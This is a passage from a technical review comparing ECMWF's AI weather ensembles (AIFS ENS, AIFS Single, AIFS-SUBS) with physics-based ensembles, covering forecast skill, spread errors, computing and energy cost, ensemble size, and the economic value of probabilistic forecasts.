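| AIFS Single | 1 | about 30 km | 15 days, four times a day |
| AIFS ENS | 51 | about 30 km | 15 days, four times a day |

For the second week, forecasters therefore get a new AIFS ENS every 6 hours but a new IFS ENS only every 12.

The control run in IFS ENS has no perturbations. In AIFS ENS, the control starts from the unperturbed analysis, but the network still adds random noise at every step, so the control is also a random draw from the possible outcomes. According to *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, a chapter of ECMWF's user guide, the control is more accurate than the other members, possibly by the equivalent of 6 to 12 hours of lead time. This is probably because it starts from the unperturbed analysis.

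ECMWF has kept AIFS Single running alongside the ensemble. Moldovan and colleagues note that models trained on squared error take less computing to train, so they are convenient for trying out new features. Users also see AIFS Single next to ensembles. ECMWF's AI cyclone products contain 52 tracks, 51 from AIFS ENS and one from AIFS Single. The European and global flood forecasting services plot river forecasts driven by AIFS Single as lines over the range from IFS ENS (Sleigh 2026, *ECMWF Updates*).

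### Version 2 and the new analysis

ECMWF's *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* (2026) lists ocean waves, snow cover, tropical cyclone tracks and a new level at 10 hPa among the additions. The training objective now scores the forecast at several spatial scales, which replaces the smoothing of the previous state that had kept height contours from becoming wiggly. Version 2 also imposes physical limits that AIFS Single already had, such as no negative rainfall. Clare and colleagues report that these changes reduce artefacts in the ensemble. In AIFS Single, the large tropical overturning circulation now forms correctly, and forecasts for 50 and 100 hPa gained about three days of skill.

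ECMWF had to upgrade the AI models on the same day as the physics-based one, because Cycle 50r1 changed the analysis from which all of them start. The new analysis was more accurate, but it made version 1 worse, increasing errors in 2-metre temperature by up to 20%. A network learns the patterns in the analyses it was trained on, including their errors, so it can perform worse when it starts from a more accurate analysis that differs from them.

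ECMWF had five months of prototype data for adapting the models. Chantry and colleagues found that mixing these data into the existing fine-tuning data worked better than a separate final round of training on them. Problems remained in the Arctic, however. In January to March 2026, AIFS Single v2's errors in 2-metre temperature there were up to 30% larger than version 1.1's when each model was scored against the analysis it started from. The increase was smaller when the models were scored against observations. AIFS ENS also lost skill in the region.

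The spread of AIFS ENS does not reveal this kind of error, because all its members share one set of weights.

In mid-2026 Sleigh, who heads ECMWF's integrated forecast systems, had tentatively scheduled version 3 of both models for the last quarter of the year, and the configuration was not yet confirmed. ECMWF's *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (2026), published on 12 October, still describes version 2 as operational.

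### AIFS ENS against IFS ENS

*AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) compares version 1 of AIFS ENS with IFS ENS, using forecasts started twice a day from 1 March 2024 to 1 March 2025, with lead times of 1 to 15 days. It scores both ensembles against ECMWF's analyses and against observations from weather balloons and ground stations.

| Forecast variable | AIFS ENS v1 compared with IFS ENS |
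|---|---|
| Most upper-air variables | Better, by up to 25% |
| Temperature at 100 hPa | Worse, but less so against balloons |
| 2-metre temperature at stations | Better at all lead times |
| 24-hour precipitation at stations | Better in the first half of the forecast only |
| 10-metre wind speed at stations | Worse |

AIFS ENS sometimes scored worse than IFS ENS at short lead times when compared with ECMWF's analyses, but not when compared with balloon and station observations. The analyses are partly short IFS forecasts, so they probably share some of the IFS's errors and make IFS ENS look more accurate than it is.

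From days 10 to 15, AIFS ENS kept its average advantage in 2-metre temperature, but it no longer had one in rainfall and was behind on surface wind. Lang and Magnusson report, however, that even for temperature, unrealistic cold spells occasionally appeared beyond day seven at high altitudes and in a few other places, including the Red Sea. These errors would matter little to a farmer or an energy trader in lowland Europe, but a hydrologist working on snowmelt in the Andes should be wary.

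Haiden (2026) reports in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* that AIFS ENS lowered the CRPS by up to 15% for 2-metre temperature and up to 10% for temperature at 850 hPa. At day five in winter, AIFS ENS typically made 10% to 20% fewer large temperature errors outside the tropics, and occasionally 50% fewer. In the first days, it improved forecasts of 2-metre temperature but not of the air above, which Haiden links to the network's training on ECMWF's land-surface analyses.

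### Too much spread in version 1

AIFS ENS v1 had too much spread, unlike ensembles built from first-generation AI models. For example, ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* reports that the members' temperatures at 850 hPa were too far apart between days 2 and 8.

Lang and Magnusson suspect the starting perturbations, as Lang and colleagues did for AIFS-CRPS. ECMWF scales them to suit IFS ENS, but AIFS forecasts have smaller errors and may need smaller perturbations. Haiden puts the AIFS error in 850 hPa temperature at day five about 10% below that of the IFS. If an AI ensemble had the spread of a perfectly calibrated IFS ensemble and errors 10% smaller, its ratio of spread to error would be

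$$\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 1.11$$

Real perturbations do not grow identically in the two models, so this only indicates the likely size of the effect.

AIFS ENS could still outperform on most scores because a moderate error in spread barely worsens the CRPS. Excess spread matters more for rare events. An outcome at least two standard deviations above the ensemble mean has a true probability of 2.3%, but an ensemble with 20% too much spread gives it a probability of 4.8%. Someone who acts on small probabilities would then prepare for about twice as many events as they should.

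The excess did not affect every variable. For 2-metre temperature at day five, Haiden found that spread matched error more closely in AIFS ENS than in IFS ENS. In both ensembles, spread averaged over a large area was a useful guide to day-to-day changes in error, information that a single run cannot supply.

It is unclear whether version 2 removed the excess. ECMWF (2026) updated its list of known issues for AIFS ENS when version 2 went live, and re-scaling the perturbations is listed there as under investigation. Smaller perturbations do not appear in any published list of changes in version 2, but the new training objective could still have altered the spread.

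The excess spread in 850 hPa temperature had disappeared by about day eight, which fits the theory that initial perturbations do not raise the maximum spread. Beyond day ten, AIFS ENS had a different and more serious problem.

### Artefacts beyond day ten

At long lead times, AIFS ENS v1 could develop patches of physically impossible values beneath high ground, mostly in sea-level pressure and 1000 hPa temperature. Under the Andes, for example, both variables describe air that does not exist. Models fill in such values by convention, and little in the network kept them from drifting. Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, shows the problem in a day-15 forecast and notes that it seems to develop after day ten.

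The artefacts can also corrupt the estimate of uncertainty. According to ECMWF's user guide, they may appear in some or all members, and not always at the same lead time. When only some members are affected, the spread becomes very large. In a forecast from 24 June 2025, the temperature spread at 1000 hPa reached 8 to 14 degrees in parts of the southern Andes only six days ahead. That spread came mainly from a fault in the model, but a reader of the forecast map would take it for extreme uncertainty about the weather.

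In *Inference with AIFS-ENS v.1 on S2S Timescales*, a post on ECMWF's user forum, Aodhan reported cold biases over mountains. The respondent confirmed them and explained that AIFS ENS was trained for lead times of up to about ten days and does not generalise well beyond that. Biases and artefacts grow with lead time, and a coarser version of the model tends to be more stable. AIFS-CRPS was trained on even shorter forecasts of 12 steps, whereas a 15-day forecast takes 60.

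### AIFS Single beside the mean and the members

ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* attributes the model's smoothness to squared-error training and reports too little energy at scales below 1,000 km, a shortfall that increases slightly with lead time. Temperature contrasts weaken, so a program that draws fronts where the contrast exceeds a threshold will find fewer of them later in the forecast. Where the sky should be completely clear or completely overcast, AIFS Single tends to forecast partial cloud cover.

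An ensemble mean is smoother still. Magnusson measured the activity of 500 hPa height at day six:

| Field | Activity | Share of the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 124 m | 100% |
| ECMWF's high-resolution run | 121 m | 98% |
| AIFS Single | 120 m | 97% |
| Mean of IFS ENS | 110 m | 89% |

By this measure, AIFS Single resembles an ordinary physics-based run far more than it resembles the ensemble mean. At long lead times, the highs and lows in the ensemble mean weaken as the members diverge, but AIFS Single still produces highs and lows of nearly normal strength. Its forecast does not indicate which of them most members would share.

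Peak winds are an exception, since they depend on small features. In two-day forecasts of Storm Éowyn in January 2025, AIFS Single placed the strongest winds better than the IFS control did and gave the storm a similar central pressure, but its highest wind speed was 33 metres per second against 46.

#### Consistent forecasts that can still be wrong

Forecasters without an ensemble often judge confidence by whether successive runs agree. ECMWF measures the opposite, which it calls jumpiness. Let $Y_4$ be the four-day forecast for a given date, $Y_3$ the forecast made a day later for the same date, and so on to the analysis $Y_0$. Then

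$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\lvert Y_i - Y_{i-1}\rvert \;\ge\; \lvert Y_4 - Y_0 \rvert$$

The sizes of the changes from each forecast to the next, and from the last forecast to the actual value, add up to the net change when the forecasts move steadily towards the actual value. They add up to more when the forecasts flip back and forth. Forecasts of 10, 14, 9 and 12 degrees followed by an actual 11 change by a total of 13 degrees, for a net change of 1. Four forecasts of 10 degrees followed by an actual 18 count as perfectly smooth, although all were eight degrees too low.

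Haiden found that in winter 2025–26 AIFS Single was about 20% less jumpy from run to run than the IFS control for temperature at 850 hPa, and close to the IFS ENS mean up to day five. This is partly a good sign, because a more accurate model should change its forecast less, and Magnusson counts fewer very poor forecasts over Europe from AIFS Single than from the IFS. But consecutive AIFS forecasts also differed less at large scales, where the maps had hardly been smoothed, and the slower divergence seemed to be linked to rain. Magnusson suggests that the network may smooth the heat released in storms, which would slow the growth of errors, or that it may have smaller systematic errors in those situations.

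If the first explanation is right, AIFS Single's forecasts appear more consistent than the atmosphere's predictability justifies, so their consistency is a poor guide to confidence. The small spread that Selz and Craig found in Pangu-Weather makes this explanation plausible. The question is still open, and Magnusson describes the work as ongoing.

The forum thread *AIFS Single v2 and AIFS ENS v2* shows how hard it is to judge a single long-range run. A user noticed a large discrepancy in forecasts over the western tropical Pacific and suspected a bug in the new version. The reply acknowledged that the uncertainty of deterministic forecasts is difficult to assess at longer lead times. ECMWF checked whether the new AIFS Single runs were abnormal by comparing them with the existing AIFS Single and AIFS ENS, and they fell within the range of both. AIFS ENS v2 did produce some more extreme outliers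 in the region.

### Two events in April 2025

Storm Hans brought extreme rain and snow to the southern Alps on 16 and 17 April 2025. One site recorded 446 mm in 24 hours. Lang and Magnusson tracked how forecasts of 24-hour precipitation averaged over a half-degree box in the Italian Alps changed as the date approached. Both AIFS ENS and IFS ENS indicated early that an extreme event was possible, and their forecasts developed in similar ways.

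Both ensembles also forecast too little rain. In individual members from a 54-hour forecast, the overall pattern was right but the maxima were too low, more so in AIFS ENS than in IFS ENS. Lang and Magnusson name resolution as a likely factor. A model with a 30 km grid spreads the rain that falls on one steep valley over a much larger area. The ensembles were useful as a warning, but a flood forecaster would still have needed to correct the amounts.

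The two ensembles disagreed, however, about the heatwave in France on 30 April 2025. At Troyes, in the north-east, they performed similarly in the longest-range forecasts. From about seven days ahead, AIFS ENS predicted higher temperatures than IFS ENS, and its forecasts were closer to the observed values. IFS ENS was still too cool a day before the event. ECMWF was investigating why IFS ENS underestimated this heatwave and others in late spring and early summer.

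The members of IFS ENS shared a cool bias, which their spread could not reveal. A second ensemble, built differently, would at least have shown that the temperature was uncertain. But ten days ahead, neither system had the advantage that AIFS ENS later gained, so the Troyes case supports using AI ensembles one week ahead but not two weeks ahead.

### American systems

NOAA, the US weather agency, put three AI systems into operation in December 2025. AIGFS is a deterministic model, and AIGEFS is a 31-member ensemble based on GraphCast. HGEFS combines AIGEFS with the 31 members of the physics-based GEFS. NOAA reports that this hybrid does better than either ensemble alone.

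Pooling helps most when the systems disagree. For two ensembles of equal size with means $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ and spreads $s_1$ and $s_2$, the variance of the pool is, to a close approximation,

$$s^2 = \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{2} + \frac{(\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2)^2}{4}$$

Suppose two ensembles each have a spread of 3 degrees, but one is centred on 14 degrees and the other on 18. The pooled ensemble has a spread of 3.6 degrees and gives some weight to both forecasts. In HGEFS, though, both halves start from GEFS states, so an error in the GEFS analysis can affect all 62 members.

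Forecasters have relied on an AI ensemble most visibly for tropical cyclones. The US National Hurricane Center consulted Google DeepMind's cyclone forecasts alongside physics-based models in the 2025 and 2026 seasons. DeepMind's system produces 50 scenarios for up to 15 days. The center's forecasters still write the official forecast, whose tracks extend five days, so their use of the system provides good evidence about the first week and almost none about the second. They also have to allow for the fact that DeepMind's FGN tends to underestimate peak winds.

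### Forecasts for six weeks

ECMWF has recently extended its AI ensemble well past day 15 with AIFS-SUBS, which makes experimental real-time forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell, ECMWF, 4 December 2026). It adapts AIFS ENS to a grid of about 1 degree and 24-hour steps, so a six-week forecast takes 42 steps instead of 168. The coarser grid is consistent with the forum's explanation that coarse models remain more stable over long runs.

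Any skill at this range depends on processes that affect the weather for weeks. One is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical rain that moves slowly eastwards. Another is sudden stratospheric warming, a disruption of the winds high above the Arctic. Such events happen only a few times a year, so one test year would contain too few of them. ECMWF therefore kept 2007 to 2011 out of the training data and used those five years for verification.

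AIFS-SUBS matches the probabilistic skill of the physics-based extended-range ensemble from week two to week six and has much smaller systematic biases. Its forecasts of the rain-bearing part of the Madden–Julian Oscillation stay skilful about eight days longer. In real time, 45 of its members predicted the stratospheric warming of 10 November 2026 17 days ahead.

ECMWF's public charts show how a centre presents a forecast when almost none of the information in the starting analysis remains. The AIFS-SUBS forecast started on 29 November put most of Europe about 1 degree above normal for 21 to 28 December. "Normal" is the model's own climate, calculated from its forecasts for the past 20 years, and comparing against it removes much of the model's bias. ECMWF tells readers to treat the map as a shift in the odds relative to that climate, not as a precise forecast for Christmas week.

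## The cost of many members

Each member of a physics-based ensemble starts from its own state, so the computer has to solve the model's equations separately for every member at every time step. Fifty-one members therefore take about 51 times as much computing as one run. Bauer (2016) points out in *2 years into ECMWF's Scalability Programme* that they also produce 51 times as much output.

### Members against resolution

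Alexe and colleagues put the run time of one 15-day IFS member on the 9 km grid at about an hour on 96 processors, not counting the time to write the results. Each node of ECMWF's supercomputer holds two such processors (Treiber 2024, *ECMWF Site Update*), so one member takes up 48 nodes and all 51 take up 2,448. The whole machine has 7,680 nodes (Balsamo, Brown and colleagues 2023, *Ensemble Forecasting at ECMWF*), so the ensemble fills nearly a third of it for an hour, twice a day. Even with the shorter runs at 06 and 18 UTC, the ensemble uses under 4% of the machine's time over a day. But a forecast loses value as it ages, so ECMWF needs a machine large enough for the peak. These figures are for the model version that went live in June 2023, and later versions may differ somewhat.

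A centre that gains computing power can run more members or use a finer grid. Halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of grid columns and roughly halves the time step, so each forecast needs about eight times as much computing. ECMWF (2023) reported this increase when it moved the ensemble from 18 km to 9 km, along with 2.5 times as much data to write. The same computing power could have run about 400 members at 18 km.

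For medium-range forecasts, ECMWF has consistently preferred a finer grid to more members. The ensemble has had 50 perturbed members since December 1996 (Leutbecher 2017, *Ensemble size*), when the grid spacing was about 120 km. In 2016 ECMWF was aiming for a 5 km ensemble by 2025, a target it missed. For forecasts up to six weeks ahead, where local detail matters less, it chose more members. In 2023 it increased these forecasts from 51 members twice a week to 101 members every day, on a grid of about 32 km.

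Balsamo and colleagues report that storing numbers with half as many digits cut the computing needed to run the ensemble to 58% of its former level. ECMWF then used most of the saving to raise the number of vertical levels from 91 to 137, which brought the computing back up to 88% of the original level.

### Under a minute on one processor

According to ECMWF's user guide, an AIFS ENS forecast needs one graphics processor for less than a minute. One processor could therefore produce all 51 members in under an hour, the time IFS ENS needs on 2,448 nodes. When ECMWF launched AIFS ENS in July 2025, it said the system was over 10 times faster than the physics-based one and used about 1,000 times less energy.

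Part of the 1,000-fold energy saving comes from the coarser grid, which has a spacing of 31 km instead of 9 km. If energy use rises eightfold each time the spacing is halved, the IFS would use about 41 times less energy on a 31 km grid than it does now, which leaves a factor of about 25 for the network itself. Whether 25 or 1,000 is the fairer figure depends on the use. AIFS ENS forecasts upper-air temperature better than the 9 km ensemble despite its coarser grid, so the full saving applies there. The 1,000-fold figure is less fair for forecasts of wind in a narrow valley, where the coarser grid is a disadvantage.

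AI ensembles also differ in how much computation they need. GenCast, a diffusion model, makes 39 network calls per 12-hour step, or 1,170 in a 15-day forecast. AIFS ENS, trained on the CRPS, makes one call per 6-hour step, or 60. Lang and Magnusson say that this makes models like AIFS ENS potentially orders of magnitude more efficient to run. Diffusion models still need little computation compared with physics-based models. Alexe and colleagues' diffusion version of the AIFS produced a 15-day member on a 1-degree grid in about 2.5 minutes, using one graphics processor.

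*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) describes what is probably the system that needs the least computing so far. It runs 51 members for 15 days in 69 seconds on a single older processor. Its CRPS for 2022 was lower than that of IFS ENS on 96% of 570 combinations of variable and lead time. However, its 1.5-degree grid is too coarse for local weather, and the forecasts started from ERA5, which forecasters do not have in real time. Starting from ECMWF's operational analysis raised the CRPS by 9% to 14% on day one but by less than 1.5% after day ten.

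### Starting states and training

AIFS ENS starts from the same physics-based analyses as IFS ENS, and these take a lot of computing to produce. In Bauer's 2016 breakdown of ECMWF's operational computing, the ensemble forecasts took 32% of the node time, the main analysis 15% and the ensemble of data assimilations 17%, so the starting states took as much computing as the forecasts. A centre that replaced its physics-based ensemble with a neural network would save the forecasts' share but still have to run the analysis. Models such as GenCast, which start every member from one analysis, could also do without the ensemble of data assimilations.

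Training also takes a lot of computing. Lang and colleagues trained the 30 km, two-member version of AIFS-CRPS on 128 H100 graphics processors for about 7 days, or roughly 21,500 processor-hours. They trained the 1-degree version on 64 processors for about 4 days. Alexe and colleagues found that diffusion and CRPS training need about the same amount of computing on a 1-degree grid.

ECMWF has since reduced the computation needed for training. *AIFS ENS v2* (2026) reports a training time of about a week on 32 processors. The table also includes figures that Cheon collected for other models. The chips differ in speed, so small differences between the figures mean little.

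| Model | Grid | Training |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS-CRPS | 0.25 degrees | 896 H100-days |
| FGN | 0.25 degrees | 490 TPU-days |
| AIFS ENS v2 | 0.25 degrees | about 224 GH200-days |
| GenCast | 0.25 degrees | 160 TPU-days |
| U-Cast | 1.5 degrees | 11.8 H200-days |
| Sonny-ENS | 1.5 degrees | 2.7 A40-days |

For an ensemble of ordinary size, training takes far more processor time than running. At one minute per member, running 51 members four times a day takes about 1,240 processor-hours a year. Training AIFS-CRPS took 21,500 hours, enough for 17 years of such forecasts, but ECMWF replaced the first operational version after ten months. If a centre retrained every year using the same number of hours, running would take more time than training only above about 900 members.

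Rough estimates also suggest that AI models use less energy. In *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026) found no published measurements of the energy used per forecast by the weather systems they assessed, so they estimated it from run times and hardware. For three deterministic AI models running four times a day for a year, training made up more than 99% of the estimated total. They also cite an estimate by Rieutord and colleagues that AI models use 21 to 1,273 times less energy over a year than a physics-based model, with training included. The wide range shows how uncertain the saving is. The estimate also leaves out the energy used to produce ERA5, which all these networks need for training.

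Using less energy per member may not reduce the total, because a centre can use the saving to run more members, as *Diffusion-LAM* (2025) notes. If each AI member uses a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based one, an ensemble of 51,000 members would use as much energy as IFS ENS does now.

### Storing the output

Brenowitz and colleagues' figure of 70 GB for one field, one member and 600 start dates follows from the size of the grid. A 0.25-degree grid has about 1.04 million points. Two forecasts a day for 14 days make 28 maps per start date, and each value takes 4 bytes:

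$$1{,}038{,}240 \times 28 \times 600 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 70 \text{ GB}$$

Brenowitz and colleagues could download data at about 10 MB per second from TIGGE, an archive of operational ensembles, so the 3.5 TB for 50 members would take four days. They add that storing and reading a full ensemble to score it can be a bigger job than training the network.

At the scale of the Huge Ensembles project, storage becomes the main obstacle. Mahesh and colleagues' network takes one second per six-hour step, so a 15-day forecast with 7,424 members needs about 124 processor-hours. The same forecast with the 9 km IFS would occupy ECMWF's entire supercomputer for almost two days. But storing the network's output for all 74 variables at every step, for the 92 start dates, would take about 12.6 petabytes. Colfescu and colleagues quote roughly 10 kg of CO₂ equivalent per terabyte per year, so keeping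 that archive would emit about 126 tonnes a year.

Researchers can avoid much of the computing and data handling that large ensembles require. Scoring on a 1.5-degree grid instead of a 0.25-degree one cuts the data by a factor of 36. In *How many ensemble members are desirable?*, Leutbecher finds that tests with as few as 2 to 8 members can predict how a model change would affect the score of a 50-member ensemble, provided the tests use fair scores and the members are interchangeable.

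### What more members do for the average score

The factor $1 + 1/M$, by which a reliable ensemble's expected CRPS exceeds that of an unlimited one, comes from the way the score counts pairs of members. Of the $M^2$ pairs, $M$ compare a member with itself and contribute nothing. If $x$ and $x'$ are two members and $y$ is the outcome, the expected score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert x-y\rvert - \frac{M-1}{2M}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lvert x-x'\rvert$$

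In a reliable ensemble the outcome behaves like another member, so both averages equal the same distance $D$. The score then becomes

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)\frac{D}{2}$$

where $D/2$ is the score of an unlimited ensemble. A single realistic run scores twice that. Ten members are 10% worse than an unlimited ensemble, and 50 members are only 2% worse. Leutbecher checked the rule with 200-member IFS ensembles from 92 days in summer 2016, and it held well.

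By this measure, going from 50 members to 100 gains 1%. The 400 members that ECMWF could have run at 18 km in 2023 would have improved the CRPS by less than 2%, so the finer grid, which improved a wide range of scores, was probably the better choice. Talagrand and colleagues concluded in an older study, which Leutbecher cites, that 30 members were enough. In *Demonstrating the value*, Machete and Smith disagree with advice to stop at 8 or 16 members.

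The number of members a forecast needs depends on which statistic the forecaster wants to estimate. LMU Munich's *How large does an ensemble need to be?* (2022) describes a 1,000-member experiment that tested how large an ensemble must be before its sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of members, as it eventually must in theory. The error in the ensemble mean did so with fewer than 10 members, while the standard deviation needed up to 100. The 95th percentile showed no clear sign of this scaling even with 1,000.

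Other results also show that forecasts of the tails benefit from large ensembles. Leutbecher calculates that, for a bell curve, the score of the 98th percentile is 7% worse with 50 members than with an unlimited number, and 2% worse with 200. In an AI system for forecasts several weeks ahead, average scores levelled off by 20 to 30 members, but the 95th percentile was still improving at 90 (*Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026)).

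### Rare events

An event with probability $p$ is missing from all $M$ members with probability $(1-p)^M$. A 50-member ensemble would therefore give a 1% event a chance of zero about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.6$).

| Members | CRPS above that of an unlimited ensemble | 1% event missing from every member | 0.1% event missing from every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 99% |
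| 50 | 2% | 60% | 95% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 13% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.004% | 37% |
| 7,424 | 0.01% | practically never | 0.06% |

Seeing the event at least once is a low bar. The estimated probability also has to be steady enough to use, and its standard error, as a fraction of $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Mp}}$$

With 50 members, an estimate of a 1% chance is typically off by 1.4 percentage points, more than the chance itself. With 1,000 members, the typical error is 0.3 points. Reducing it to a tenth of the true value takes about 9,900 members, far more than any centre could run with a physics-based model at 9 km.

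A forecaster can reduce the need for a larger ensemble by fitting a smooth curve to 50 members and using its tail to estimate the chance of a rare event. This works best for quantities whose distribution is close to a bell curve, such as temperature several kilometres up in the LMU experiment. Rain had a highly skewed distribution in that experiment, so the choice of curve would matter much more.

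### Errors that all members share

All these calculations assume that the members and the real weather come from the same distribution. If they don't, a larger ensemble converges on the wrong answer. For example, a value more than two standard deviations above the centre of the true distribution has a 2.3% chance of occurring. An ensemble with 20% too little spread would give it a 0.6% chance, as would one with the right spread but a centre half a standard deviation too low. In either case, about 31 of 5,000 members would show such a value, instead of about 114.

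An under-dispersive ensemble gains less from adding members. The formula for the expected CRPS implies that going from $M$ members to an unlimited number improves the score by $\mathbb{E}\,\lvert x-x'\rvert/(2M)$, which is smaller when the spread is smaller. In the earlier day-ten example, the members should have had a spread of 87 m. If a 50-member ensemble had half that spread, adding unlimited members would improve its CRPS by about 0.5 m, while correcting the spread would improve it by about 4 m.

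Version 1 of AIFS ENS predicted traces of rain in arid regions, usually less than 0.1 mm in six hours, which Lang and Magnusson describe as a systematic bias. More members would have estimated the model's false probability of rain more precisely, without correcting it.

Almeida and colleagues compared AI ensembles of 2 to 50 members by how well they picked out extremes for a given amount of computing. AIFS ENS did better at every size and for every variable than the ensembles they made by perturbing deterministic networks. Each smaller ensemble was a single random draw of members from the full 50, so the exact margins are uncertain.

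## Decisions made with and without stated uncertainty

Extra members and a well-tuned spread are worth paying for only if they lead someone to a better decision. The usual way to put a figure on this is the cost-loss model, which *GenCast* traces to a 1952 paper by Thompson. A user can pay a cost $C$ to protect against an event, or do nothing and suffer a loss $L$ if it happens. When the event has probability $p$, doing nothing costs $pL$ on average, so the user should protect whenever

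$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it would prevent differs from user to user, and a forecaster seldom knows it. Someone who can protect cheaply against a ruinous loss should act on a small chance of bad weather, while someone whose protection costs nearly as much as the loss should wait for near certainty.

### A worked example at ten days

Suppose a fruit grower receives 100 frost forecasts, each for ten days ahead. On 20 of them the chance of frost is 30%, and on the other 80 it is 5%, so about 10 frosts occur. Protection costs 10 and an unprotected frost costs 100, so protecting the crop is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 10%.

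| Strategy | Times protected | Unprotected frosts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Always protect | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Follow a single forecast of the likeliest outcome | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Follow one realistic run | 10 | 8 | 900 |
| Protect when the stated chance exceeds 10% | 20 | 4 | 600 |
| Perfect knowledge | 10 | 0 | 100 |

A forecast of the most likely outcome never triggers frost protection, because frost is less likely than not even on the riskier days. A single realistic run shows frost about 10 times, but 8 of those are on days without frost.

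With the same forecasts, the results depend on how much a grower loses from a frost. A grower who loses 40 has a threshold of 25%. Ignoring the forecast costs that grower 400, using the probabilities costs 360, and following the single run costs 420. A grower who loses 1,000 should protect every time, at a total cost of 1,000. Following the single run would cost 8,100.

The probabilities have to be reliable. If an ensemble with too little spread turned the 30% days into 8% days, the first grower would never protect and would be back at 1,000. The grower would also be back at 1,000 if an ensemble with too much spread turned the 5% days into 12% days, because the grower would then protect every time.

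Probabilities fitted to a single forecast's past errors can recover some of the loss, depending on the type of forecast. Frost follows 20% of the realistic run's warnings and 9% of its all-clears, so the grower's best choice is still to follow the run and pay 900. A forecast close to the conditional mean could do better, but only if it were colder on days with a higher risk of frost.

### The value of ensembles and single runs

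To compare forecasting systems across users, researchers express the saving as a share of the saving from perfect knowledge:

$$V = \frac{E_{\text{climate}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{climate}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Each $E$ is an expected expense, and $E_{\text{climate}}$ is the lower of the expenses from always protecting and never protecting. In the example, $V$ is 0.44 for the probabilities and 0.11 for the realistic run. A negative $V$ means the user would do better to ignore the forecast.

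Zhu, Toth and colleagues applied this measure to American forecasts from April to June 1999 in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (2001). They compared a 14-member ensemble with two single runs, one on the same grid and one on a grid twice as fine. The ensemble and the finer run each took roughly ten times the computing of the coarse run. The events were 500 hPa heights outside the tropics falling into one of ten equally likely ranges.

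Zhu and colleagues found that, one day ahead, the ensemble was more valuable to most users, but those with a cost-loss ratio between 0.2 and 0.5 did better with a single run. From five days on, virtually every user did better with the ensemble. The researchers calibrated the ensemble on February's forecasts but the single runs on the test period itself, which favoured the single runs.

The value curves stop at seven days. On a broader measure of how well a forecast separates occasions with the event from those without it, a ten-day ensemble forecast scored as well as a six-day single forecast. Much of that gap arises because a user of the ensemble can choose a threshold for acting, such as 1, 5 or 12 members showing the event, whereas the raw single run gives only a yes or no. At five days, the single runs lay only slightly below the ensemble's curve at the one threshold they had.

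More thresholds explain only part of the ensemble's advantage. Zhu and colleagues cite several studies in which, from about day four onward, ensembles beat single forecasts with fitted probabilities. They think this is mainly because ensembles distinguish predictable days from unpredictable ones. With only 14 members, their own ensemble had negative value for users with very low cost-loss ratios, who need to know whether a chance is 1% or 5%.

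Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, reached similar results for ECMWF's forecasts of temperature and rain, according to Zhu and colleagues. An ECMWF newsletter article reports that the control forecast, a single run, still had substantial skill six days ahead for temperature anomalies over Europe in early 1998, though less for large anomalies than for small ones. The article's skill score, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, equals $V$ for a user whose cost-loss ratio matches the event's long-run frequency, and $V$ is lower for users with other ratios.

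The results for AI ensembles compare one ensemble with another. *GenCast* tested its model against IFS ENS on 2019 weather. For heat above the 99.99th percentile and a cost-loss ratio of 0.05, GenCast had 1.9 times the value of IFS ENS one day ahead and still had more value at five and seven days. For tropical cyclones and a ratio of 0.01, its value was higher by 11% at one day, 38% at three and 106% at five. With 50 members, the smallest nonzero probability is 2%, so a user with a ratio of 0.01 has to act if even one member shows a cyclone.

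None of these value figures extends to day ten. *GenCast* includes a wind power test that does, although it measures accuracy rather than money. The test converted forecast winds at 5,344 wind farms into electricity and totalled the output by region. The model's CRPS was about 20% better than that of IFS ENS for the first two days and remained significantly better out to day ten.

These are all potential values. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that the actual value may be lower if conditions change or if users choose their thresholds from too few past cases. It may also be lower if people do not act as the formula prescribes.

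### What people do with probabilities

*A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*, by Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, tested those benefits with a game about salting roads. LeClerc (2014) developed the game further in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a dissertation supervised by the psychologist Susan Joslyn.

LeClerc recruited 304 people, mostly psychology students, to manage a road company through 120 winter nights. Each night they could salt the roads for \$1,000 or risk a \$6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting paid whenever the chance of frost was at least 17%. Participants who played well earned a few dollars of real money. Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some saw only this, while others also saw the chance of frost as a percentage, the same chance as a number of days out of 100, or advice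 on whether to salt, which always followed the 17% rule.

LeClerc also varied the forecasts' accuracy. In one half of the game the average error was 3.3 degrees Fahrenheit, and in the other it was 6.5. For the 150 participants who saw the more accurate forecasts first, the table shows how much more they spent per night than the best strategy would have cost.

| Forecast shown | Extra cost, small errors | Extra cost, large errors | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
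|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | \$140 | \$521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | \$127 | \$459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | \$91 | \$355 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | \$89 | \$320 | 2.82 |

The half with large errors is the better guide to long-range forecasts. LeClerc looked at nights on which salting was the right choice in both halves. When the errors doubled, people with probabilities went from salting on 64% of those nights to 72%, while people with only a temperature or advice went from 63% to 58%. The people without probabilities could see that the forecasts had become worse, but could not tell that the risk of frost had gone up.

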